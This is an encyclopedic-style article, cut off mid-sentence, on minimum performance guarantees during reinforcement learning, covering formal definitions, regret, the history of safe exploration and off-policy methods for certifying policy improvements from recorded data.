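# Minimum performance guarantees during reinforcement learning

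## What a minimum performance guarantee during learning requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. It can perform badly while learning, which does real damage if it is steering a robot or choosing a patient's treatment. A minimum performance guarantee is an assurance that performance will stay above a stated level throughout learning, not only once learning has finished. Singh, Barto and colleagues called for such minimum levels in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), and later researchers have proposed several different ways to provide them.

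### The parts of the problem

One example is a hospital robot that has to learn a good route for carrying medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. The robot's control program is the *agent*, and the corridors, lifts, trolleys and people around the robot are the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the *state*, here the robot's position, and picks an *action*, such as going forward or turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. In this example, the robot earns nothing until it reaches the ward, then up to 100 points, with fewer points the later it arrives. One trip is an *episode*, and the total reward over the trip is the *return*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. "Always follow the main corridor" is a policy.

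The agent learns the reward of the action it took, but not which action would have been best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) uses this point to distinguish the field from learning by labelled example. The robot can therefore find out whether the passage behind the laundry is a shortcut only by going down it. Taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them is called *exploration*. The passage may save five minutes, or it may end at a locked door and make the medicine an hour late.

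The usual mathematical form of the problem is a *Markov decision process*. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, write the version with episodes as

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, H, P, r, s_1).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $s_1$ the starting state. $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $r_h(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return,

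$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

and the best policy is the one with the highest value, $V^{*}$. If the agent knew $P$ and the rewards, and the building were small enough to list state by state, it could work out the best route without leaving the pharmacy, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But it does not know $P$, and that is why it has to explore.

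### On-line learning, simulators and records

*On-line* learning means learning while acting on the real system, so every mistake has real consequences. The agent can also learn in a simulator, or from records of what other people or programs did. Exploration then does no direct harm, since a simulated robot can hit a simulated wall repeatedly without damage. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes learning from records as inherently safe during training because the agent never interacts with the environment.

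In an experiment from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), several methods trained entirely inside a learned simulator and entered no unsafe states during training. DrQ-v2, a standard algorithm that learned directly in the environment, spent roughly 50,000 steps on off-limits grass before it reached its best scores. The simulator-trained methods avoided unsafe states by construction, because they didn't act in the real environment while training, so the result doesn't show how their policies will behave outside the simulator. The comparison does show that a minimum during learning is hard to guarantee only when the learning happens on-line.

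### Four choices that define a floor

A *performance floor* is the lowest acceptable performance at any time during learning. Stating one precisely requires four choices.

A guarantee can set a minimum reward, such as 60 points for every trip, or a maximum for a separate cost. Wachi and colleagues survey requirements of the second kind. Some define a cost $c(s,a)$, say 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and keep the total under a limit. Others name a set of forbidden states, such as the stairwell, and limit visits to it, which is the special case where the cost is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. The choice between reward and cost matters because an agent can earn a high reward while still causing harm. DrQ-v2 ended with the highest return in the grass experiment, around 2,800, but kept driving over grass after training because it had learned to maximise return and not to avoid grass.

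**The floor can be absolute or relative.** An absolute floor is a fixed number, such as 60 because the ward cannot wait any longer for its medicines. A relative floor is set against the performance of a *baseline policy*, the policy already in use, which performs acceptably but may leave room for improvement. If the main corridor scores 75 and the hospital accepts a loss of 20%, the relative floor is also 60. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) allows the baseline to be either a value or the performance of a policy. The robot cannot guarantee an absolute floor of 60 on its first trip unless someone already knows a route that scores 60. It can always meet a relative floor by following the baseline, but that floor will be low if the baseline performs poorly.

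**The period** over which the floor must hold may be each step, each episode, or only the running total. Per-step requirements are typical of work aimed at planetary exploration or healthcare, according to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A floor on the running total is much looser, because good trips can offset bad ones. If the robot scores 100 on each of its first 40 trips, it can score 0 on the next 26 without its average falling below 60. Li and colleagues object that each episode is a physical event, and that a robot learning to walk should not suffer damage in any of them.

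Within a single episode the gap between periods is narrower than it looks. Suppose the robot may have at most three collisions per trip. Wachi and colleagues turn such a total into a per-step rule by tracking the budget that remains. Leaving out discounting (the practice of giving later costs less weight), the budget starts at the limit $\xi$, each step's cost reduces it, and the rule at step $h$ is

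$$c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi - \sum_{i<h} c(s_i, a_i).$$

If this condition holds at every step, the limit on the total also holds, and vice versa. After two collisions, the robot is allowed one more.

A performance floor can hold always, with high probability, or on average. An average guarantee is much weaker than the other two, since nineteen trips with no damage and a twentieth with 100 units still meet an average limit of 5 units a trip. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares average and strict limits in a very small decision problem. The best policy under an average limit caused very different amounts of damage from one episode to the next, whereas the best policy under a strict limit of 5 caused exactly 5 in every episode.

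Proofs usually settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability. The learner builds its policies from random data, so the policies are themselves random, and *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* concludes that guarantees about them should be probabilistic. A guarantee for learning as a whole must limit the probability of a failure on any trip, not just on each trip separately. A 1% chance of failure on each of 100 independent trips gives a 63% chance of at least one failure ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

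The chance of at least one visit to the stairwell can never exceed the expected number of visits, so an average limit of 0.01 visits per trip also keeps the chance of a visit to 1% or less. A probabilistic limit of 1% does not keep the average to 0.01, because a robot that enters the stairwell on one trip in 100, and then spends 50 steps stuck there, has 0.5 expected visits per trip. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, with a suitable cost, a limit on the expected total implies the probabilistic limit, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

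Li and colleagues settle all four choices in one line. Write $F$ for the floor, $\pi_k$ for the policy that the agent follows in episode $k$, and $K$ for the number of episodes. They require

$$\Pr\left[\,V^{\pi_k} \ge F \ \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.01. The measure is reward, the level is $F$ (which they set somewhat below the baseline's value), the period is the episode, and the certainty is $1-\delta$ over the whole of learning. One detail is easy to miss. $V^{\pi_k}$ is an *expected* return, so a policy worth 65 on average can score 20 on an unlucky trip without breaking the guarantee. That makes the formula weaker than the walking-robot argument suggests, since a robot can still fall over while following a policy that is acceptable on average.

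The guarantee must also hold for all $k$, including while the policy is still changing. Many methods described as "safe" guarantee a safe policy only after convergence. Wachi and colleagues sort published algorithms by this criterion. Among the on-line methods in their table that limit expected total cost, only DOPE has a proof of safety during training as well.

### Two learners and one floor

Researchers commonly judge a learner by its *regret*: the reward it loses over the whole of learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Over $K$ episodes,

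$$\text{Regret}(K) = K\,V^{*} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} V^{\pi_k}.$$

Murphy calls the growth of regret over time the main quantity of interest in the theory of reinforcement learning. It is a sensible measure, but the learner that does better on it may still perform too badly during learning for any hospital to accept.

Suppose two robots make 100 trips each. The best possible return is 100 and the floor is 60 on every trip. Learner A explores aggressively, scores 0 on its first 20 trips, finds the best route, and scores 100 on the other 80. Learner B scores 75 throughout. (For simplicity, each score is also the expected return of the policy behind it.)

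| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the last trip | 100 | 75 |
| Total return | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Regret | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Trips below the floor | 20 | 0 |

A has better final performance than B and, after trip 80, lower regret, because A's regret stops growing at 2,000 while B's keeps growing by 25 a trip. But A fell below the floor on 20 trips, and on each of them the ward got no medicine.

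Kaelbling and colleagues recommended regret over speed of learning because a fast learner may incur "unnecessarily large penalties" on the way, and regret counts mistakes whenever they occur. It therefore includes A's 20 failures. But regret is a sum, so losing 100 points on each of 20 trips counts the same as losing 20 points on each of 100 trips. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) give a medical example in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, where regret cannot distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. They show that even an algorithm with an optimal regret bound may keep making severe mistakes forever, provided that they become rare enough.

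One alternative is to count bad episodes. Dann and colleagues write $N_\varepsilon$ for the number of episodes in which the policy falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee puts an upper limit on $N_\varepsilon$, with high probability, for one chosen $\varepsilon$, and their stronger criterion does so for every $\varepsilon$ at once. If the best return is 100, a floor of 60 requires $N_{40} = 0$. Learner A has $N_{40} = 20$, so it violates the floor, but it could still satisfy both kinds of guarantee because they allow a finite number of bad episodes at any point in learning.

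Whether A meets the guarantee also depends on the period over which performance is measured. Under a running-total floor, A is in breach until trip 50, when its average reaches 60. If the same 20 failures came at the end, the running total would never fall below the floor, although the ward would still go without medicine 20 times.

B's record is not impressive either, since a robot that ignored everything it saw and kept to the main corridor would score 75 forever. A floor on its own is a poor goal because the surest way to meet it is to learn nothing. Li and colleagues therefore seek the smallest possible regret among learners that meet the floor.

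### The main views

Researchers disagree about how to get both, and about which kind of minimum is worth guaranteeing. Some would train the policy in a simulator or on recorded data and let it act on the real system only once training is finished. Singh and colleagues preferred to let the agent learn on-line, but to use engineers' knowledge of the task to restrict it to acceptable actions. Work on *conservative exploration*, such as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), requires that the learner never do significantly worse than the baseline policy. Researchers who use *constrained* Markov decision processes, which have a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep within a limit, want a strict limit only on harm and let reward vary.

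*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes conservative exploration, which restricts the learning algorithm, from constrained decision processes, which restrict the optimal policy through signals that may be unrelated to reward. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since DOPE belongs to the constrained family and also stays within its limit during training.

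## Why early research left the requirement out

Singh and colleagues called minimum performance during learning "a topic not addressed by prior RL research". Their claim covered only reinforcement learning, and only a minimum that a designer can ensure rather than a general wish to avoid mistakes. Within those limits it holds up. But control engineers had worked on closely related problems for thirty years, and a few reinforcement learning researchers had come close to addressing this one.

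### What existed before 1993

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Fel'dbaum developed *dual control*, a theory of controlling a system whose characteristics are unknown at the start. The controller tries to run the system as well as present knowledge allows, while also experimenting so that it can run the system better later. Someone driving an unfamiliar car faces the same choice between a smooth journey and a few hard stops to learn how the brakes respond. Fel'dbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works out the best decisions by reasoning backwards from later ones, can find the best compromise in principle, although the calculation is often impractical.

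This is the exploration dilemma, stated three decades early, but without a minimum performance requirement. A controller that maximizes total performance will run an experiment that performs very badly whenever the later gains outweigh the loss.

*Adaptive control* came closer. Engineers developed it in the 1960s to keep a system stable and performing well when its dynamics are uncertain or change over time, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026). In one common form, the engineer specifies how the system should respond, and the controller adjusts its settings as it runs until the real response matches. Early versions tuned these settings by rules of thumb, and *Regret Analysis* (2025) reports that an experimental X-15 aircraft with such a controller crashed in 1967. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) includes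 proofs of stability and robustness among the fundamental results from seven decades of the field.

Adaptive control research did, then, address what happens while the controller is still learning, but it guaranteed stability rather than a minimum level of performance. Stability would stop a hospital robot from swerving more and more wildly about the middle of the corridor, but it would not ensure that the medicine reached the ward on time. The guarantees were also limited. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, notes that those from the 1980s were all asymptotic, meaning that they described behaviour in the long run, even for the standard problem of a linear system with quadratic costs. *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge* (2020) points out that traditional schemes could become unstable and that the improved versions relied on known bounds on the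 system's parameters and disturbances.

The nearest precedents within reinforcement learning were systems with some built-in protection. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one from 1990 in which Maes and Brooks fixed a set of behaviours in advance and let the program learn only when to use each. In 1992 Clouse and Utgoff let a human teacher watch the learner and supply an action whenever the teacher thought it necessary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) classes this method as safe exploration. Both methods could prevent some disasters, but neither guaranteed a minimum level of performance.

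Robots with protective reflexes are weaker evidence against the claim because of their dates. José del R. Millán described a mobile robot with reactive "instincts" to prevent catastrophic failure. A neural network gradually replaced these instincts as it learned. He presented the work at a workshop of the same 1993 conference, so it did not predate the paper by Singh and colleagues.

### The measures in use

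Singh and colleagues did not explain why the field had not addressed the question, so any explanation is a reconstruction. Some are better supported by documents than others.

One possible reason is how researchers judged a learner. In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues listed the measures in use. The most common kind of proof showed that an algorithm would eventually converge to optimal behaviour, which they called "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". An agent that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum may be worth more than one that reaches 100% after a very slow start. They thought it more practical to measure how quickly an agent converges to near-optimal behaviour, or how well it performs after a given time. Of the measures they listed, they favoured regret.

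None of these measures guarantees a minimum level of performance during learning. Learner A, the robot that failed its first 20 trips, passes the convergence test and also performs well after 50 trips. Only regret reflects its failures, and Kaelbling and colleagues added that results about regret were "quite hard to obtain".

The list is documented, but the claim that it kept people from asking for a performance floor is an inference. The lack of demand for a floor may instead have shaped the list, since researchers who don't need a floor have no reason to measure one.

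### What the convergence proofs required

The proofs themselves suggest a more technical reason. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, was one of the field's early breakthroughs. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When it takes $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

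$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one new result moves the estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, that rewards are bounded, and that for every pair $(s,a)$ the learning rates on successive tries satisfy

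$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

The second condition makes the corrections shrink fast enough for random noise to die away. The first requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including rolling into the stairwell, because each $\alpha_i$ is less than 1 and a finite number of tries can only produce a finite sum. Watkins and Dayan conceded that this "may be considered a strong condition", but replied that no method could guarantee finding the optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker one.

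There are ways to meet this condition and still keep a performance floor, though the two appear to conflict. The condition covers only the actions available to the agent, so a designer can leave out the dangerous ones, which is roughly what Singh and colleagues did. Watkins and Dayan also noted that the experiences need not follow on from one another, so some could come from a simulator.

The definition of the floor also matters. Suppose the main corridor scores 75, the floor is 60, and the passage behind the laundry scores 0 because its door is locked. If the robot tries the passage on a random fraction $p$ of its trips, its expected return is $75(1-p)$, which is at least 60 when $p$ is at most 0.2. The robot can therefore keep trying the locked door forever if the floor applies to *expected* return, but it can't try the door even once if the floor applies to the actual result of every trip.

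The condition is part of the theorem, but it is again an inference that it discouraged work on minimum performance guarantees. It did give anyone who wanted to prove optimality a good reason to keep exploring everywhere.

The theorem also doesn't cover the reward that the agent collects while its estimates converge. The cliff walk in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how much this can matter. An agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, and the direct route runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move, but stepping off the cliff loses it 100 and sends it back to the start. It usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but one time in ten it picks an action at random.

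In Sutton and Barto's cliff example, Q-learning learns the optimal path, which runs along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off because it moves at random 10% of the time. One random move in four is towards the cliff, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall, and ten such steps carry a 22% chance of at least one. Sarsa is a similar algorithm that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Its estimates therefore include the risk of stepping off the cliff at random, and it learns a longer path further from the edge. Sarsa earns more reward than Q-learning during learning, even though its path is not optimal. If the random moves are gradually reduced to zero, both algorithms end up on the optimal path.

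Sarsa doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance either, because it also has to fall off the cliff to learn that the cliff is there. The example appeared after 1993, so it illustrates the gap but is not evidence of what researchers thought at the time.

### Cheap failures

Researchers could also ignore bad performance when it had no consequences. The most celebrated success of the period was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program. Kaelbling and colleagues report that its strongest version trained on 1.5 million games against itself and then lost to top human players by a single point over 40 games. Losing a practice game harmed no one. Crites and Barto's lift controller existed only in simulation, where it cut the squared waiting time to less than half that of the system most often used in real buildings.

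However, three of the five robotics and control projects in the same survey used real robots. One learned to juggle a stick after about 40 attempts, another learned to push boxes, and a team of four collected small disks. These robots could fail, for example by dropping the stick, without much damage.

In the fifth project, the task itself included minimums. A machine had to fill food containers so that their average weight over a shift was at least the declared weight and no container fell below a lower limit. Kaelbling and colleagues treat these rules as part of the task, not as conditions on how the program learns. The program typically cut waste by a factor of ten in simulations, and several American factories later adopted it.

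The well-documented use of games and simulators can only be part of the explanation. It may explain why there was little pressure to solve the problem, but not why researchers with real robots didn't pose it. Even Singh and colleagues, who had expensive hardware in mind, tested their method in simulation.

### The wish to build in little knowledge

Kaelbling and colleagues described the attraction of reinforcement learning as the ability to program an agent by reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task. A minimum performance guarantee interferes with this because, as García and Fernández explain, an agent that knows nothing has to visit a harmful state before it can label the state as harmful. Somebody must give the agent outside knowledge for it to avoid such states from the start.

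Several researchers at the time described, and wanted to change, a preference for giving the agent as little prior knowledge as possible. Singh and colleagues complained of an "erroneous impression" that problems should be set up with low-level actions, such as single accelerations of a robot. Andrew Moore argued at the 1993 workshop that neither fewer nor more assumptions are automatically better. Three years later, Kaelbling and colleagues concluded that the field must give up *tabula rasa* learning, in which the agent starts as a blank slate. They had noticed that every real system in their survey worked only after its builders added knowledge by hand.

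This explanation has the best support. Contemporaries documented a preference for learning without prior knowledge, which would explain the missing requirement, because guaranteeing a minimum level of performance from the first episode is impossible without such knowledge. However, these contemporaries were critics of the preference and may have exaggerated how common it was. In successful applications, people built in plenty of knowledge when they had to.

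Even then, they mostly did so to speed up learning. Kaelbling and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues as an example of using "reflexes" to keep an agent alive and pointed in the right direction until learned knowledge overrides them. This technique is useful, but it drops the permanent restriction to acceptable actions that was the point of the original proposal.

### The 1993 workshop and the control literature

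The workshop on robot learning shows most clearly what researchers knew and didn't know. In *Robot Learning*, his report on the meeting, Cohn lists avoiding catastrophic failure among its main themes. He notes that learning in few trials is useless on a real robot if those trials crash it into walls. Singh's approach avoided failure implicitly, but Cohn thought "an unnecessarily large margin of safety" might hold it back. Terry Sanger proposed instead a controller that smoothly extends its range and detects when its strategy is about to fail.

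The objection about safety margins was serious, because a restriction wide enough to exclude nearly all bad policies may also exclude the best ones. A controller that approaches its limits step by step might lose fewer good policies. But Sanger's controller has to recognise an impending failure in time, which a fixed restriction doesn't require.

The participants also agreed that they "should become more familiar with the literature on dual control". Some researchers in the field did know control theory, however. Sutton, Barto and Williams had presented reinforcement learning as a form of adaptive optimal control at the American Control Conference in 1991, and Singh and colleagues cite that paper in their opening sentence.

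More reading would not have supplied the missing requirement either. The recommendation to read more came from a discussion of exploration and exploitation, not the one about broken robots, and dual control balances those two aims without setting a minimum for performance. Adaptive control had more to offer on safety, but Kaelbling and colleagues pointed out that it assumes the structure of the system's dynamics is known and only the parameters need estimating. Its results didn't transfer easily to an agent that didn't know that structure.

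### How attention grew

Researchers became interested in risk almost at once, but much of their work concerned the finished policy. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can mislead and wrote that most researchers in the field had not considered risk "until now". García and Fernández reproduce one of his examples. If we omit a small term common to every figure, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 every time. The usual criterion, expected return, favors the first policy by one point.

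Heger proposed a version of Q-learning that looks for the best worst case. It replaces the averaging in the update with a minimum:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{b} \hat{Q}(s',b)\right\}.$$

An estimate can fall but never rise, so one very bad result permanently lowers an action's estimate. The agent still has to experience that result before it can learn to avoid it. García and Fernández make this criticism of most methods that change the criterion, saying that agents keep encountering dangerous situations until their estimates are accurate.

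In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found credible ways to make them safe. They proposed constraints that override even a direct order. For example, an agent told to free disk space must not delete a file that has no backup unless it backs the file up first. The planning program checks each effect of an action against every constraint before adding the action to its plan. This check works because Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state and that its actions have fully predictable effects. Such an agent does not need to explore, so the proposal does not address learning.

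*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) took up the case that Weld and Etzioni had left out. Gordon's agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata (diagrams of states and permitted transitions) and use an evolutionary method to change them while operating. A program formally verifies the plan at the start and after every change, and repairs it if it breaks a constraint. Gordon also proved that certain kinds of change can never violate certain classes of constraint, so the program doesn't need to recheck those constraints after those changes. Her method is much closer to what Singh and colleagues had asked for, because the protection lasts throughout learning. However, the constraints apply to behaviour, not return, and the plan must be simple enough to verify.

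In 2002 Perkins and Barto returned to the idea of designing the learner's actions so that every choice is acceptable. That year Mihatsch and Neuneier wrote in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms still optimised expected return, although this had not always proved suitable in practice.

When García and Fernández surveyed the field in 2015, there was still no established way to classify the work. They defined safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, or respect safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" means the definition includes methods that protect only the finished policy. They divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They reported that most of the first group, apart from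 those with explicit constraints, aim to produce a safe policy at the end rather than to make exploration safe.

A table in the survey classifies thirty methods. Only four date from before 2000, and only one, Clouse and Utgoff's human-teacher method, from before 1993. The table omits the method of Singh and colleagues. One entry, a 2006 method by Geibel, requires the expected return to stay above a threshold. García and Fernández recommend such a constraint where a reasonably good policy already exists and exploration must not push performance below a margin, which is nearly the 1993 requirement. They also object that a threshold on expected return doesn't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

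### How long the neglect lasted

Claims that a subject has been neglected need some caution because they often come from people introducing their own remedy, as Singh and colleagues, Heger, and Mihatsch and Neuneier all were. The survey by García and Fernández is better evidence because they had reviewed the literature, and they described most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions. They also mention a 2009 competition in which programs learned to hover a helicopter. The organisers scored performance after the learning phase, so a crash during learning didn't count directly against an entrant.

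The general neglect of risk was ending by the mid-1990s, but guarantees during learning came much later. Recht wrote in 2018 that his survey of reinforcement learning had left out the harder case in which "you get one go" and cannot reset the system for another episode. He considered the best approach unsettled even for linear systems. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) combined adaptive control with reinforcement learning to guarantee stability online for two classes of nonlinear system. Its conclusion describes this as "a first step towards online machine learning with provable guarantees" and leaves open how to close the gap between keeping a system stable and controlling it optimally.

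## The view that learning should happen away from the real system

An agent that trains in a simulator, or on records of an existing policy, avoids Recht's case, in which the learner has only one attempt. On this view, it is best to avoid the 1993 requirement altogether, so that only the finished policy needs a guarantee.

### The case for learning elsewhere

Perkins and Barto, who built safe on-line learners, conceded in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002) that when engineers know a system's dynamics, "on-line learning is not strictly necessary", because the agent can learn in simulation instead.

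Simulation is also fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) could train a policy on 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would need 46 days.

When there is no simulator, it may still be possible to learn a policy from records of the system's past operation. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where an online learner might have to wait years to see the result of each treatment. They also mention software that runs on many devices and is slow to patch, so that one bad update does widespread harm for a long time. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the people in charge of a system will be hard to persuade to adopt a learned policy if it might do considerably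 worse than the present one. Learning from records can give them an assurance about the new policy before they switch.

That assurance is also simpler to prove. Li and colleagues had to prove a statement about every policy $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ that the agent follows while it learns. If the hospital deploys a single learned policy $\pi$, it only needs to show that $V^{\pi} \ge F$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

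### Testing a policy on old records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to give this guarantee from records alone. The user chooses the floor $F$ and the error probability $\delta$. The algorithm either proposes a policy that performs below $F$ with probability at most $\delta$, or reports "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays in place.

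The difficulty is that the records show how the old policy $\pi_b$ performed, not the candidate $\pi$. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. It multiplies each recorded return $R$ by a weight, which measures how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the recorded actions:

$$X = R \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $X$ over many trips approaches $V^{\pi}$, although nobody has run $\pi$.

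Suppose the hospital robot makes one choice per trip. The main corridor scores 75, and the passage behind the laundry, whose door is now open, scores 95. The old policy takes the corridor on 80% of trips and the passage on 20%, so it is worth 79. The candidate would take the corridor on 40% and the passage on 60%. A recorded corridor trip gets the weight $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and counts as 37.5 points, while a passage trip gets $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and counts as 285. With 80 corridor trips and 20 passage trips in the records, the average is

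$$\frac{80 \times 37.5 + 20 \times 285}{100} = 87,$$

which is exactly what the candidate is worth.

A real sample would not match the true proportions so neatly, so the algorithm compares the floor with a lower confidence bound and not with the average. Thomas and colleagues offer three bounds. The strict one comes from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same three authors. For $n$ trips it is

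$$\bar{Y} - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $Y$ is $X$ cut off at a ceiling $c$, $\bar{Y}$ is its average and $s$ its standard deviation. The ceiling stops a few enormous weights from dominating the result. This bound makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Student's *t*-test gives a higher bound by assuming that the average follows a bell curve, which is roughly true only for large samples. The third method, the bootstrap, estimates the spread of the average by resampling the recorded returns 2,000 times.

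For the robot, with $\delta = 0.05$, $c = 285$ and the same proportions of trips throughout, the first two bounds are:

| Recorded trips | *t*-test bound | Strict bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| 500 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| 1,700 | 83.0 | 79.0 |

If the floor is 60, the *t*-test accepts the candidate after 100 trips, but the strict bound does not. If the hospital requires at least the old policy's 79, the *t*-test needs about 500 trips and the strict bound about 1,700. The candidate is 8 points better than the old policy in both cases, and the extra trips are needed only to show this.

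An algorithm that tests hundreds of candidate policies on the same records will probably find a bad one that passes by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the records to pick a single candidate, then test it once on the rest.

They tested the method on *mountain car*, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the strict bound, the algorithm found an improvement it could certify from 900 recorded attempts. It needed only 400 when it limited how far the candidate policy could move from the old one, which made it less likely to pick a candidate that suited only the training records. With 5,000 attempts, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

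Thomas and other colleagues later extended this design beyond reinforcement learning under the name *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines the behaviour to avoid and the acceptable probability of it, and the algorithm must either meet that limit or return no solution. The behaviour can involve measures other than the main reward. *SNPL* (2025), for example, tests candidates against several "guardrail" measures at once. It picks the most promising candidate among those whose lower bounds all pass, and returns the baseline if none do. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a learner that can decline to choose in uncertain cases and leave them to the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended.

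### Repeated deployments

A hospital that has deployed one improved policy can collect new records and look for another. Daedalus, an algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, repeats this process. In each round, it runs the best policy certified so far for a fixed number of episodes, adds the results to the records, and tests a new candidate.

Daedalus learned faster than a single round of policy improvement with the same amount of data. After 200 attempts at mountain car, a single round gave an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the two less strict bounds. Its later data came from better policies, which made it easier to certify further improvements. This result weakens the case for keeping learning entirely away from the real system, because the gain came from collecting new data on that system. Daedalus is in effect a slow online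 learner, similar to conservative exploration.

The risk also adds up. Each round has a probability of at most $\delta$ of certifying a policy below the floor. Over $k$ rounds, the 2015 paper put the probability of at least one such error at no more than $2\delta$. That was a mistake, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected to

$$\min\{1, k\delta\}.$$

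With $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee is therefore empty after 20 rounds. The hospital can keep the total risk over 20 rounds to 5% by setting $\delta = 0.0025$ for each round. Every test then needs only about 1.8 times as many trips, because $\delta$ enters the strict bound through a logarithm.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues ran a variant that reuses old test records in later rounds. Those records have already influenced the choice of candidate, so the proof no longer strictly applies once the policy has changed. Thomas and colleagues judged this effect to be small, and the results support them. The variant never certified a bad policy in a small gridworld or in an advertising problem based on a large company's data. In mountain car, it certified a bad policy in under 0.6% of cases, below the 5% they had allowed.

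### Keeping the old policy where records are scarce

Importance sampling works badly on long tasks because it multiplies the weights of successive choices. In the robot example, the average squared weight is $0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2 = 2$. If each trip involved ten such choices, the average would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a single trip that matched the candidate could outweigh thousands of others. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes the variance of importance sampling as exponential in the length of the task.

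Laroche and colleagues avoid the weights. Their algorithm uses the records to estimate the probability of each transition, then looks for the best policy in the resulting model. This is dangerous if done naively. Suppose that in 1,000 trips the old policy took the corridor 700 times, the lift 290 times and the passage 10 times, and that those 10 trips happened to go very well. An ordinary learner would send every future trip down the passage because of ten lucky results.

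*Baseline bootstrapping* prevents this with a threshold $N_\wedge$ on the number of times an action appears in the records. (The name has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap above.) For any action $a$ that the old policy tried fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in state $s$, the new policy must copy the old probability:

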